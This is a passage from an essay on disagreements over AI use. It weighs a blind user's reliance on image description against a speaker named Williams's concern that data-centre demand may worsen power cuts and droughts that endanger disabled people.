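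Other disagreements over values concern who bears the burdens of using or refusing AI. The notice for Williams's talk describes a divide between people with the privilege to opt out of artificial services and people forced into the labour that sustains them. Opting out is also easier for some than for others. A sighted professor who gives up chatbots loses some convenience, while a blind man who gives up image description may have to ask a neighbour to read him his bank statement. A supporter of remaking AI would say he should not have to make that sacrifice for a principle.

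Williams can reply that his privacy puts other disabled people at risk. In the interview, they warn that data centres are likely to make power cuts and droughts more frequent and severe, and recall disabled people in California sharing backup power during fire-season outages. Engineers would have to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a power cut, but whether keeping one person's bank statement private justifies any added risk to somebody on a ventilator is a question of values. So is whether the blind man should have to justify that risk when sighted users of the same data centres don't.
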